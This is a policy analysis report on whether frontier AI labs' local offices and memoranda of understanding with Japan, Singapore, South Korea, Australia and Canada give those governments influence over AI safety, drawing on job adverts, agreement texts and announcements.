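# Frontier AI labs' local offices and middle-power influence over AI safety

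## Background: who the parties are and what is in dispute

Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train many of the most capable AI models, opened offices in countries such as Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Australia. They often signed a cooperation agreement with the host government at about the same time. People in AI policy disagree about what the host countries gain in safety from these arrangements. Some expect a local office to let the government see new models earlier and give it more influence over the company. Others think the office mainly helps the company sell its products, and may make the government less willing to regulate it.

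### The parties

A frontier lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what is currently possible. Some lawmakers have tried to define that limit with a number. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 AI transparency law, counts a model as frontier if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) applies that threshold to developers worldwide. Using published third-party estimates of training computation, it places France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere below the threshold, though both build and release general-purpose models.

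Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly, and Schwab and colleagues define it by a state's place in the AI economy. A middle power hosts no frontier developer, but its market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models. Such a state must govern models built elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax". This description slightly overstates the case for a lab with a local subsidiary, which hires people, signs leases and files tax returns under local law, but it holds for decisions about training and release, which stay at head office. The United Kingdom also counts as a middle power because Google DeepMind, though headquartered in London, belongs to an American parent.

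A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. The British one is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 study of the British, American and Japanese bodies, found that all three were technical institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, and that none had regulatory powers. In 2026, Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, but only the European Union had given its body, the AI Office, power to act on its findings.

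### Why middle powers depend on American models

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France and the United Kingdom. According to the Center for a New American Security's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of state-backed AI projects, 90 percent of the computing power needed to develop and run frontier AI is in the United States and China.

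The way labs deliver their models deepens the dependence. A lab such as Anthropic keeps the trained model on servers that it owns or rents. A customer in Seoul sends a request over the internet, directly or through a cloud company, and receives an answer. Because the customer never holds a copy, the lab can end the service at any moment, and so can a government with authority over the lab. In June 2026, the US government restricted two Anthropic models. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, businesses that reached the models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same moment as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on the supplier. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to one of those models to fifteen partner countries, as Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment point out in *How Middle Powers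 Can Survive the AI Race* (2026).

Many governments have responded by paying for their own computing centres and models. In the CNAS index, more than three-fifths of the national infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve a US company. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. According to the index, a state that builds a data centre to escape American cloud companies remains exposed to American technology at a different layer. Other governments choose this dependence. Chatham House, the London think tank, calls their strategy "alignment", in which a state commits itself to one superpower's technology and expects guaranteed access and lower costs in return. Partnering with frontier labs is one way to do this.

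### Kinds of local presence

Some forms of local "presence" cost several hundred times as much as others, and a host country has less leverage over a lab that can leave cheaply.

The most common kind of local office is a sales and policy office, whose staff sign up customers, support them and talk to ministries. Setting one up is cheap. *Asia Pacific office fit-out costs* (Molloy, 2026) reports averages of US$2,029 per square metre in Singapore and US$1,994 in Tokyo, so fitting out 1,000 square metres in either city costs about US$2 million. A lab that leaves has to pay the rest of the lease and some severance, and may lose some customers.

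An engineering or research site needs about as much floor space as a sales office, but its value lies in its staff, who may have taken years to recruit and may not agree to move. A lab that closes such a site loses some of its engineering or research capacity, which gives the host country somewhat more bargaining power. Local engineers may also be able to answer technical questions from a safety institute that a sales team would have to pass on to San Francisco.

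A data centre is a much larger commitment. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* puts construction at US$15.2 per watt in Tokyo and US$14.5 in Singapore, the two most expensive markets in its index. At the Tokyo rate, a 100-megawatt site costs about US$1.5 billion, which covers only the building and its power and cooling systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical capital cost of US$44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which US$30 billion goes on computing hardware. An owner who leaves early can move or sell the servers, but must leave behind most of what the remaining third paid for. The servers also lose value quickly. In a separate Epoch AI model of a one-gigawatt American site, the yearly cost is about US$7 billion if the equipment lasts seven years and US$13 billion if it lasts three.

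Two things limit the leverage a host country gains over a lab from a local data centre. First, a cloud company or local partner often owns the site and rents capacity to the lab, so the owner bears the loss if the government restricts the site, unless the contract says otherwise. Second, CNAS (2026) observes that chips, frontier models and cloud software remain under American control even where domestic firms build and run the facility.

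A legally required representative, the most minimal form of local presence, is a person or firm in the country that answers to the authorities for a company based abroad. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires one from foreign AI businesses that have no physical office in Korea and exceed certain thresholds, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, lists the thresholds as total revenue of one trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of ten billion won, or a million daily users in Korea. Under the draft decree the representative could be a law firm, the Asia Business Daily reported, so compliance may cost no more than a retainer. Refusing to comply would also cost little, since the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, according to Chambers'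 *Fintech 2026* (2026), a legal guide. But a large lab can escape the duty itself only by opening an office or giving up most of its Korean business.

### Kinds of influence

A host government might want any of four things from a lab, and success with one does not imply success with the others.

A middle power might want early access to a model. One form of this is pre-deployment testing, in which the developer lets an outside body use a model before release. The testers measure what the model can do in areas such as hacking or biology and try to break its safeguards. They may also run human uplift tests, which measure how much the model adds to what a person could already do. They then report to the developer, which decides whether to change anything. Early access also includes use of a model while its release is restricted. UK AISI had this kind of access to Anthropic's Mythos and in April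 2026 published an evaluation of the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

Early access normally depends on the lab's consent, which the parties may record in a memorandum of understanding (MoU), a written statement of what they intend to do together. An MoU can name contacts, list topics for joint work and set out how each side will handle the other's confidential material. It normally has no legal force, so neither the government nor the lab can go to court if the other stops cooperating. UK AISI's access is also voluntary. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance, notes that labs can withdraw this access at any time, and that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a lab refuses access.

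A government might instead want information about risks and incidents, such as what the lab's own tests found, or what went wrong after release and whom it affected. This can matter more than early access, because a tester with a few weeks will miss problems that millions of users find. Few states have rules that guarantee them this information. Schwab and colleagues examined provisions on assessing large-scale AI risks and found that fewer than a quarter require anyone to share the result with a named authority. Another 65 percent, including those in Japan, Canada and Singapore, expressly do not require it.

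The government also wants the lab to obey local law, whether by answering a regulator's questions, paying a fine, removing a feature or protecting users' data within the country. For this it needs a law that applies to the lab and a way to enforce it. Such laws rarely cover model testing. Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on evaluating and verifying general-purpose AI across the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and only six of the provisions are in binding law.

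The most ambitious aim is to change how a lab builds or releases its models everywhere. A country with a large market can sometimes do this without intending to, if a company finds it cheaper to follow the strictest rule worldwide than to run two versions of a product. This is called the Brussels effect, and the EU's data-protection law is the best-known example. Schwab and colleagues report one argument that it mostly will not work for AI, because a provider can sell the same model everywhere and supply the extra paperwork only in Europe. The opposing argument is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that separate models for separate markets would cost too much. Each can be right about some rules, since a duty to file a report stays local but a duty to train a dangerous ability out of a model probably affects every market.

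A lab may give a government early access or information out of goodwill, or because it finds the testing useful. To make a lab obey or change its practices worldwide, a government usually needs leverage, meaning that the lab would lose something by refusing.

### The two claims

The case for local offices begins with the weakness of safety institutes, which cannot compel labs to cooperate and so depend on trust. Trust grows between people who deal with each other often. Local lab staff can explain a test result the same day, and they learn which officials can keep a secret. UK AISI is the leading example of an institute that relies on trust. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, says that labs trust the institute enough to let it test models before deployment, and that no other independent body has reached this level of access.

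A local office also lets a government put pressure on a lab without passing a new law. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires testing of generative AI that the government buys, including a new check after a major model update. It binds only companies that sell to the state, which is what a sales office exists to do. One Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies treat a ministry's guidance as an order. Such guidance presumably works best on a company with local managers and contracts to lose. When something goes wrong, a minister can also summon a named person who lives in the country. On this view, a lab's commercial motive for opening an office does not undercut the government's influence, because the more the lab sells in a country, the more it has to protect there.

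Opponents argue that the same closeness gives the lab influence over the host government. The lab controls the jobs, investment and access to the best models that the host wants, and a government that has celebrated an office's opening will hesitate to pass a law that might jeopardise it. The office's staff have sales and policy targets, and they do not decide when a model is released. *Signals in the Noise* praises UK AISI but relays the worry that working closely with the leading companies invites regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees, and weakens the appetite for enforcement. An expert on Canada interviewed by Schwab and colleagues did not expect broad AI legislation there, and attributed this to the priority the government gives to commercialisation.

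In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the AI policy writer Leicht goes further and doubts that even a determined government could succeed. Leicht argues that whenever a foreign rule becomes a real burden, a frontier developer can use its economic weight and the backing of the US administration to get around it. Leicht thinks middle powers should stop trying to steer American development and prepare for its effects at home. This is a strong argument against hoping to change models worldwide, but a much weaker one against seeking early access or incident reports, which require little of a lab. Leicht also does not deny that states can govern how companies deploy AI on their own territory.

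The British example doesn't settle the matter for the other side either. UK AISI hired skilled technical staff and built testing tools that others adopted, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models. Labs may cooperate because the tests are good, regardless of where their offices are. UK AISI's access also proved fragile, lapsing for 17 days in September 2026 after a request from the White House.

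### What evidence would favour each

The clearest evidence for the first claim would be a change in timing. After the office opened, the host's safety institute would begin to receive models before release, or would receive them sooner than the institute of a similar country without an office. Staff in the local office would pass incident reports to the host government before the press had them. Stronger evidence would be a case where the lab did something it disliked, such as delaying a release or handing over unflattering records, because the host asked and the lab had something to lose there.

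The second claim can be tested by looking at whom the offices hire and what the agreements commit the labs to do. Job lists full of sales and government-relations posts would support it, as would memoranda with firm promises about adoption and vague ones about testing. It would also be supported if a government shelved or softened a bill after a lab arrived, particularly if records showed that the lab had asked for this. If access depended on decisions in Washington regardless of which offices the labs had opened abroad, the offices would seem irrelevant to safety even where they did no harm.

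Simple comparisons will mislead here. Labs open offices in rich countries with many customers, which are also the most likely to have a capable safety institute, so offices and institutes would tend to appear in the same countries even if neither caused the other. When an office opens and a memorandum is signed in the same month, it is hard to tell which led to a later test. Some testing is also confidential, so a government that says nothing about access may still have it.

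## What the labs' offices in Asia-Pacific and Canada do

Anthropic opened five offices in Asia-Pacific in just under a year. It announced that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, travelled to Tokyo for the first opening and signed a cooperation agreement with the Japan AI Safety Institute the same week. The institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) dates the signing to 29 October 2025. An office in Bengaluru followed in February 2026, according to Capacity's *Anthropic opens Bengaluru office to build strong AI partnerships* (2026). The Sydney office opened in April (Anthropic, 2026) and the Seoul office in June. The Singapore office opened on 14 October 2026, according to Koh's *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (2026).

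OpenAI opened its Asian headquarters in Singapore in late 2024, according to Ang (2026), in *Anthropic will open its Singapore office in October*. It later opened an office in Sydney, as covered in Marketing-Interactive's *OpenAI opens first Australian office, reveals commercial partners*. Google DeepMind opened a research lab in Singapore in November 2025, according to Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is opening its first overseas AI lab in Singapore*.

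The labs rarely publish headcounts for these offices, so job adverts are the best public evidence of what the staff do. In early September 2026, OpenAI advertised 781 jobs worldwide. Of the adverts that named a single place, 75 were for Japan, Singapore, South Korea, India or Australia, and five were for Ontario. About four-fifths of the 75 were in sales, marketing, partnerships, customer support or engineering for customers. Other adverts offered a choice of locations without naming them, so the true numbers may be higher.

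| Office | Date | Purpose | Jobs and investment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: Anthropic, Tokyo | Opened October 2025 | Work with partners in industry, government and culture | No figures given | Anthropic |
| Japan: OpenAI, Tokyo | Hiring in September 2026 | Sales, support and engineering for customers, judging by the adverts | 22 jobs advertised | OpenAI |
| Singapore: OpenAI | Opened late 2024 | Serve customers across Asia-Pacific; adapt models for local organisations | 30 jobs advertised; over 200 more planned; over S$300 million | OpenAI; Ang; Tolomia |
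| Singapore: Google DeepMind | Opened November 2025 | Research | No figures given | Tolomia |
| Singapore: Anthropic | Opened 14 October 2026 | Help organisations build its model, Claude, into products; support AI training for public officers | 12 jobs advertised; planned headcount withheld | Koh |
| South Korea: Anthropic, Seoul | Opened June 2026 | Work with Korean companies, start-ups and researchers | No figures given | Anthropic |
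| South Korea: OpenAI, Seoul | Hiring in September 2026 | Sales, marketing and engineering for customers, judging by the adverts | 8 jobs advertised | OpenAI |
| India: Anthropic, Bengaluru | Opened February 2026 | Partnerships in business, education and agriculture | Local hiring, number not given | Capacity |
| India: OpenAI, Mumbai and remote | Hiring in September 2026 | Marketing, partnerships, advertising sales and administration, judging by the adverts | 8 jobs advertised | OpenAI |
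| Australia: Anthropic, Sydney | Opened 27 April 2026 | Serve customers in Australia and New Zealand; carry out its agreement with the government | No figures given | Anthropic |
| Australia: OpenAI, Sydney | Open by September 2026 | Support customers and developers first, with more technical roles later | 7 jobs advertised | OpenAI; Marketing-Interactive |
| Canada: OpenAI, Ontario | Remote hiring in September 2026 | Customer support and work against misuse, judging by the adverts | 5 jobs advertised | OpenAI |

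### Singapore

OpenAI has promised more jobs and money in Singapore than either lab has announced for any other office in the table. In May 2026, about eighteen months after the office opened, OpenAI signed its first memorandum with the government. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the memorandum together with OpenAI's commitment of more than S$300 million (about US$234 million). The main project is an Applied AI Lab, for which OpenAI (2026) plans more than 200 technical jobs "over the next few years".

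Tolomia calls this OpenAI's first overseas research lab, but the work OpenAI describes is mostly deployment. The lab will be a base for forward-deployed engineers, who work directly with customers on difficult problems. For example, an engineer might join a bank's fraud team, connect an existing model to the bank's records, and adjust the instructions and checks until the staff can rely on the results. A safety institute would want to know, for example, whether a new model could help an attacker break into the bank. Both jobs need people who can test a model carefully, but an engineer can do the deployment work without seeing an unreleased model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits $300m to boost AI skills* likewise describes applied AI as fitting models into everyday work to raise productivity. OpenAI sent its chief revenue officer and its head of public policy for Southeast Asia to the signing.

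Most of the S$300 million may go on salaries, though OpenAI's announcement contains no breakdown and its training programmes will take a share. The sum comes to S$1.5 million for each of the 200 jobs, or nearly five years' pay at the S$307,200 to S$331,200 a year that Anthropic advertised for an economist in Singapore (Mothership, 2026). A company that spends mainly on staff can cut its commitment by hiring more slowly. The premises cost far less. Ang reports that OpenAI was planning to lease another 100,000 square feet, which would cost about US$19 million to fit out at Molloy's average for Singapore.

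Of the 30 jobs OpenAI advertised in Singapore, 19 involved selling to customers, supporting them or building things for them. Another six were in hardware and manufacturing, which suggests the company also wants to be near Asian suppliers. Two were in its trust and safety team: a lead for safety response operations and an analyst to work weekend shifts on "global response". Judging by their titles, both jobs deal with misuse and harm to users after release. A government that wants to hear about incidents early might find these staff more useful than a researcher, if head office lets them talk to officials.

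Anthropic started much smaller. In June, Mothership reported Anthropic's first four vacancies in Singapore, but the company would not say whether it planned an office there. One vacancy was for the economist, who would work with governments and universities on AI's economic effects and possible policy responses. By the time the office opened in October, there were 12 vacancies, including jobs in sales, marketing, recruitment and finance. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*, notes that the company announced neither an investment figure nor a headcount. Dale Finlay, who runs the office, came from OpenAI, where he had been regional head of sales and marketing for six months. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for Asia-Pacific, told reporters at the opening that the company would share information about cyber incidents as quickly as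 it responsibly could.

Google DeepMind's Singapore lab is the only office in the table set up for research. It is exploring work with Singapore's public hospitals and clinics on AI that assists doctors, and is helping to train local scientists. Tolomia also reports that DeepMind is developing safety benchmarks with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singapore regulator, and MLCommons, an industry body that publishes AI tests. The benchmarks will test models in several languages and with material other than text. This is real safety cooperation with a host government, but the lab may have done little to start it. Singapore and Google launched a joint testing programme for AI agents three months before the lab opened, and Google and MDDI trace their partnership to a 2022 memorandum.

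### Tokyo, Seoul and Sydney

The heads of Anthropic's other offices mostly come from companies that sell software to businesses. Hidetoshi Tojo, who runs the Tokyo office, built up the Japanese arm of the data company Snowflake and had earlier led teams at Google Cloud and Microsoft. Anthropic said when it appointed him that he would focus on hiring people who understand the Japanese market and can serve its customers, although it also listed policymakers among the partners it hoped to work with. Theo Hourmouzis, the general manager in Sydney, was a senior vice president at Snowflake. KiYoung Choi, who runs the Seoul office, has led technology businesses in Korea for three decades.

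Anthropic does not say in its announcements who its country heads report to. Chris Ciauri, its managing director of international, spoke for the company on the Sydney appointment and the Singapore opening. Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, told Reuters about the plan for Seoul. So the country heads probably report to a commercial executive and are unlikely to have much say over testing or release.

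More senior people dealt with the governments. Amodei met Japan's prime minister and addressed a committee of the ruling party in the week of the Tokyo opening. Ben Mann, a co-founder, signed the memorandum in Singapore. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney for the launch there. A minister can meet someone who makes decisions about models at an opening, but after the visitors leave, the lab's most senior person in the country is usually a general manager who has to win customers.

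The Sydney office nevertheless has some responsibility for dealing with the government. Anthropic said its local team would carry out the commitments in its memorandum with Australia, as well as support companies such as Commonwealth Bank. Australian officials therefore have a local team to approach if the work stalls.

Anthropic has also supported researchers in both countries. In Australia it gave four institutions $3 million in credits for its models, to support work in areas such as genomics, precision medicine and computing education, according to Marketing-Interactive. In South Korea it promised up to 60 university researchers access to Claude to study subjects including AI safety, model evaluation and alignment. The Korean offer does more for safety research, but the researchers work for Korean universities, and Anthropic could have given them access from San Francisco.

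OpenAI opened its Sydney office without naming a local leader or giving a headcount. It has since hired Sandhya Devanathan from Meta to run Southeast Asia and Australia together, Ang reports. None of the 37 jobs it advertised specifically in Tokyo, Seoul or Sydney was in safety research, model evaluation or government relations. One Tokyo post, for an account director, involved selling to the public sector. Of the 12 research posts OpenAI advertised worldwide in its alignment and safety systems teams, nine were in San Francisco and three offered a choice of two unnamed locations. The company advertised other kinds of research posts in London and Zurich, so the absence of research jobs in Asia-Pacific does not simply reflect a rule against hiring researchers outside the United States.

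OpenAI has recruited government-relations staff for the region separately. Its job advert *Head of Asia-Pacific, Global Affairs* offered a choice of Singapore, Tokyo, Seoul or Sydney, and asked for a grasp of AI safety, privacy and competition issues and "a track record of influencing senior stakeholders". A second post, *Head of APAC Growth Markets, Global Affairs*, was in Singapore, in a team that works with both the research and the sales staff. Someone in either job could take a safety institute's request to the right researcher or lobby against a bill.

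### Canada

OpenAI sells and hires in Canada, but in September 2026 it did not appear to have a working office there. BetaKit's *“Stay tuned”: OpenAI teases Canadian office*, an earlier interview with two of its policy executives, reported that it had none and hoped to grow in the country. All five Ontario jobs it advertised in September 2026 were remote, though OpenAI said in the advert for one Toronto support post that it expected the role to move into an office later. Four of the jobs were in customer or advertising support. The fifth was for a cyber strategist on a team that deals with critical harms, which is closer to safety work than anything OpenAI advertised in Sydney. OpenAI also reaches Canadian businesses through the accounting firm KPMG, according to Digital Journal's *KPMG Canada becomes an OpenAI Elite Partner* (2026).

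OpenAI and Anthropic signed Canada's voluntary framework for data centres in September 2026 (BetaKit, *OpenAI, Anthropic sign on to Canada’s new data centre framework*, 2026). George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for foreign governments, then called Canada an "obvious place" for a data centre but said the company had made no decision (Riehl, *OpenAI managing director says Canada an “obvious place” for data centre*, 2026). A company can sign the framework without an office in Canada, so Anthropic's signature does not show whether it has staff there. Google DeepMind's Canadian research teams predate this wave of office openings.

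### Why the labs chose these countries

The labs have been open about their commercial reasons. OpenAI said when it announced its Singapore office in 2024 that Singaporeans were among the heaviest users of ChatGPT per head, and that the number of users there had doubled since the start of the year. Singapore ranked second of 121 countries, behind Australia, in Anthropic's figures for use of Claude relative to population, with nearly six times the use its size would predict. Small, rich countries do well in such rankings, but larger markets matter to Anthropic too. Smith told Reuters that South Korea, Japan and India were among its top five countries for users. When the Tokyo office opened, Anthropic said its annualised revenue in Asia-Pacific had grown more than tenfold in a year. All these numbers come from the companies themselves, in announcements meant to please the host country.

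The named customers are mostly large companies, such as Rakuten and Panasonic in Japan, Naver and Samsung SDS in South Korea, and DBS Bank and Grab in Singapore. OpenAI's programme for Australia also leans towards large companies. It promised AI training for more than 1.2 million workers and small businesses through Commonwealth Bank and the retailers Coles and Wesfarmers, and offered start-ups up to US$15,000 in credits (OpenAI, 2025).

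Governments are also customers. More than 1,500 staff at GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital services, use Anthropic's coding tool. OpenAI's Applied AI Lab will work on public service, among other areas. Anthropic said that better support for Indian languages would strengthen adoption in India's public sector. A government can threaten to cancel such a contract, but the threat becomes less believable the longer its programmers use the tool, because they would be annoyed to lose it.

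Investors from some host countries have also put money into the labs. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, first invested in Anthropic in a US$13 billion funding round in September 2025, and Koh reports that it led a US$30 billion round in February 2026. Both figures are totals from all investors, so the size of GIC's stake cannot be determined from them. GIC is also rolling out Claude to its staff, according to Constantin. In South Korea's private sector, SK Telecom invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023 and is also a customer, Potkin reported for Reuters.

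In principle, a large investor can raise a concern with a company's leadership before it becomes a public dispute. But GIC's job is to earn a return for Singapore, and a rule that lowered Anthropic's value would also lower the value of Singapore's stake. Despite the investment, Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models, Sellitto said in October 2026.

### Whether a sales office can help with safety

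The evidence fits the view that Anthropic and OpenAI opened these offices mainly to enter or expand in a market. The order of events in Australia also supports this view. TechRepublic's *Anthropic opens Sydney office to support AI growth in APAC* (2026) reported the plan on 11 March, before Anthropic signed its memorandum with the government, and gave customer demand as the reason. Talks with officials may already have been under way, but customer demand was a sufficient reason to open the office without them.

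But a sales office can have its own reasons to cooperate on safety. Finlay said that lack of trust is the main obstacle to adoption in Southeast Asia, and that customers in Singapore set high standards for reliability and security. If so, a sales manager has a direct interest in good relations with the local safety institute, whose approval would reassure customers such as banks and ministries. The manager has the most reason to cooperate when it takes little effort, as with a workshop or a shared test in the local language. The manager would probably not support a request to delay a release, because that would reduce sales.

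An office with policy or research staff does not necessarily work on AI safety. Anthropic's economist is to work with governments on jobs and AI adoption. DeepMind's Singapore lab employs researchers, but much of its announced work is in medicine and science.

Job adverts also leave out staff who are already in post. A safety specialist who has been in Tokyo for a year would not appear in them, and a small office needs only one such person to be useful to a safety institute. But if an institute finds a fault in a model, most of the people OpenAI was hiring for the kind of work needed to fix it would be in San Francisco. A local manager can help by finding the right researcher and pressing for an answer. How often that happens depends on the manager's standing at head office, which outsiders cannot judge from job adverts.

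## What the memoranda of understanding promise

Anthropic made its Sydney team responsible for carrying out an agreement with the Australian government, so the terms show what at least one local office owes its host government. They are also easier to check than most because Australia published the whole text, while Japan, South Korea and Singapore have described their agreements with the labs in summaries and press statements.

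### Australia's agreement with Anthropic

Dario Amodei signed the memorandum for Anthropic on 1 April 2026, and Tim Ayres, the minister for industry and science, signed it for Australia. The text (Australian Government, 2026) would fit on two pages. After general statements about shared values, it lists ways in which the two sides "intend to cooperate and align efforts". Most of the items are topics rather than tasks.

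Two clauses cover safety. The first provides for technical exchanges and collaborations between Anthropic and Australia's safety and security bodies, including its AI Safety Institute, so that both sides understand new capabilities and risks. An exchange might be a briefing by Anthropic's researchers on their test results, or a workshop on measuring a model's hacking ability. The parties did not settle how often they would meet, which models they would discuss, or whether the institute would hear about a model before its release. In the second, Anthropic agrees to explore expanding in Australia and working with local researchers, including on AI safety. Its plan for a Sydney office had already been public for three weeks, so the part about expansion added little.

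The economic clauses are longer. Anthropic and the government plan to use the company's Economic Index, its research on how people use Claude, to study how AI affects mining, farming, healthcare and finance. They also plan to forecast how much infrastructure frontier AI will need in Australia and the surrounding region. The memorandum's firmest promise is that Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" with the government's expectations for companies that build data centres, which ministers had released nine days earlier. Outsiders could compare Anthropic's conduct with that published standard, which they cannot do for the safety clauses. But Anthropic was still exploring whether to invest in Australian data centres, so the promise would matter only if it invested.

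The last group of clauses covers start-ups, training and the public service. Anthropic offers to support skills development, give local industry and researchers some access to its infrastructure, and help government departments find uses for AI. One aim of the work with the public service is "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values". This is the only phrase in the text about how the models should behave, and the parties did not define it or set a test for it.

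The memorandum "is not intended to have legal effect". It gives Anthropic no preference in government procurement, grants or regulatory decisions, and does not stop Australia from making similar agreements with other companies. Neither side commits to any future arrangement, though they may make separate ones on particular subjects. This protects the government, which can regulate Anthropic exactly as it could before. It also means Australia did not use its buying power to secure cooperation on safety. If Anthropic stopped attending the technical exchanges, nothing in the agreement would cause it to lose a contract.

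### What only the announcement contains

Anthropic promised more in its announcement than in the document it signed. It called the commitment to work with the safety institute central to the agreement. It also said it would share its findings on the capabilities and risks of new models and "participate in joint safety and security evaluations", but neither promise is in the signed text. A joint evaluation goes further than an exchange of views, because the government's testers need to use the model themselves, agree with the company on what to measure, and see enough of the results to form their own opinion.

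The company added that the agreement mirrored its arrangements with safety institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, "where early access and technical information sharing" had helped governments. The agreement has no clause giving Australia early access, though an Australian reader could reasonably infer one from that statement. The comparison with Japan is also doubtful. The Japan AI Safety Institute's summary of the 2025 memorandum describes an exchange of information and best practice on how companies evaluate their models. Anthropic described the Japanese agreement at the time as collaboration on evaluation methods and on monitoring trends. Either Japan has access on terms that neither side has made public, or Anthropic was describing only its American and British arrangements.

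Australian ministers emphasised investment instead. In the Australian Government's press release *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic* (2026), Ayres said the memorandum showed Australia was "open for business" where investment matched its priorities. The release mentions the data centre expectations before the safety institute. On a separate page about the agreement, the Australian Government said it hoped working with Anthropic would open opportunities to influence AI development worldwide. The text contains no procedure for this, such as a right to comment on a model before its release or a duty on Anthropic to answer the institute's recommendations.

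The gap between the announcement and the text has possible innocent explanations. "Technical exchanges and collaborations" is broad enough to include joint testing, and the parties may have left the details to a separate arrangement, which the text allows. Anthropic could also write its announcement alone, whereas both sides had to agree on the memorandum. And Australia was not ready to do much testing. It was still setting up its safety institute in late May, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), which describes an agreement with the United Kingdom. Still, an official who wants Anthropic to take part in a joint evaluation can cite only a company blog post.

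In South Korea, the government announced more than the company did. The science ministry said in June 2026 that its memorandum with Anthropic would cover red-team evaluations of autonomous AI agents, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, according to the Korean news site DigitalToday. Anthropic mentioned Korean-language safety evaluation and the exchange of information on cyber threats, but not the testing of agents. The memorandum's text has not been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ministry overstated the agreement or Anthropic shortened its description.

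### Safety terms in the other agreements

The agreements that deal most directly with safety are mostly about testing methods. The Japan AI Safety Institute signed its second memorandum of cooperation, with OpenAI, on 29 May 2026. According to the institute's announcement, *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026), the two sides will "explore opportunities for cooperation" on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity, and exchange views on safety in particular industries. This wording is weaker than that of the agreement with Anthropic seven months earlier, under which the two sides were to exchange information rather than explore doing so. But OpenAI's agreement covers more subjects, since the summary of Anthropic's does not mention cybersecurity.

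South Korea's AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI in June 2026. The two will share methods and benchmarks for testing AI in high-risk fields, and exchange technical information so that the institute can build tests suited to the Korean language and Korean society, DigitalToday reported. This work is useful because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but comply with the same request in Korean, and Korean testers are better placed to notice this than testers in San Francisco. But the institute can run these tests without early access, on a model already on sale. The parties also left the specific tasks and the schedule for later talks.

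In Singapore, Anthropic's memorandum focuses much more on safety than OpenAI's. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026) divides the OpenAI agreement into three parts: the Applied AI Lab, training for workers and teachers, and wider access to AI tools. The plans include a boot camp for mid-career software engineers, hackathons for teachers, and workshops for very small businesses. None covers safety testing. Google signed a memorandum with the same ministry that day, and w.media's *Google and Singapore ink MOU to deploy frontier AI at scale* (2026) also describes a deployment agreement, although one of its aims is a secure ecosystem.

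Singapore did seek safety terms from other companies. In June 2026 it signed an agreement with Microsoft to explore ways of testing frontier models and to exchange best practices (Lee, 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). Four months later, Anthropic agreed to regular technical discussions with Singapore's AI safety bodies on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response, according to Constantin.

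Cooperation on "incident response" does not necessarily include a promise to report incidents. Two organisations can exchange advice on how to contain a runaway AI agent without either having to tell the other when it has lost control of one. Michael Sellitto came closer to promising notice at the Singapore opening, when he said Anthropic would share such information as quickly as it responsibly could. Koh reports that he was responding to a call by Singapore's senior minister, K. Shanmugam, for labs to report AI-related cyber incidents promptly. Sellitto gave no deadline, and Anthropic decides what is responsible.

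Canada's agreement is with Cohere, a Canadian company (Government of Canada, 2025, *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*). Cohere said the partnership's purpose was to transform government operations with AI and do research with Canada's safety institute (BetaKit, *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*). The larger, foreign labs have made Canada promises on single subjects. The data centre framework that Anthropic and OpenAI signed concerns electricity prices and water (Hemmadi, 2026, *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits*). OpenAI's most specific safety commitments to Canada came out of a meeting between its chief executive and a minister after a mass shooting.

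### The British agreements and early access

The United Kingdom has published its memoranda with all three labs, and only the one with Google DeepMind contains a promise of access to models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind agreed to give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The agreement also provides for joint research and more exchange of technical information, including signs that AI progress is accelerating. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) does not define "priority", which could mean access before release, access before other governments, or a quick answer to requests.

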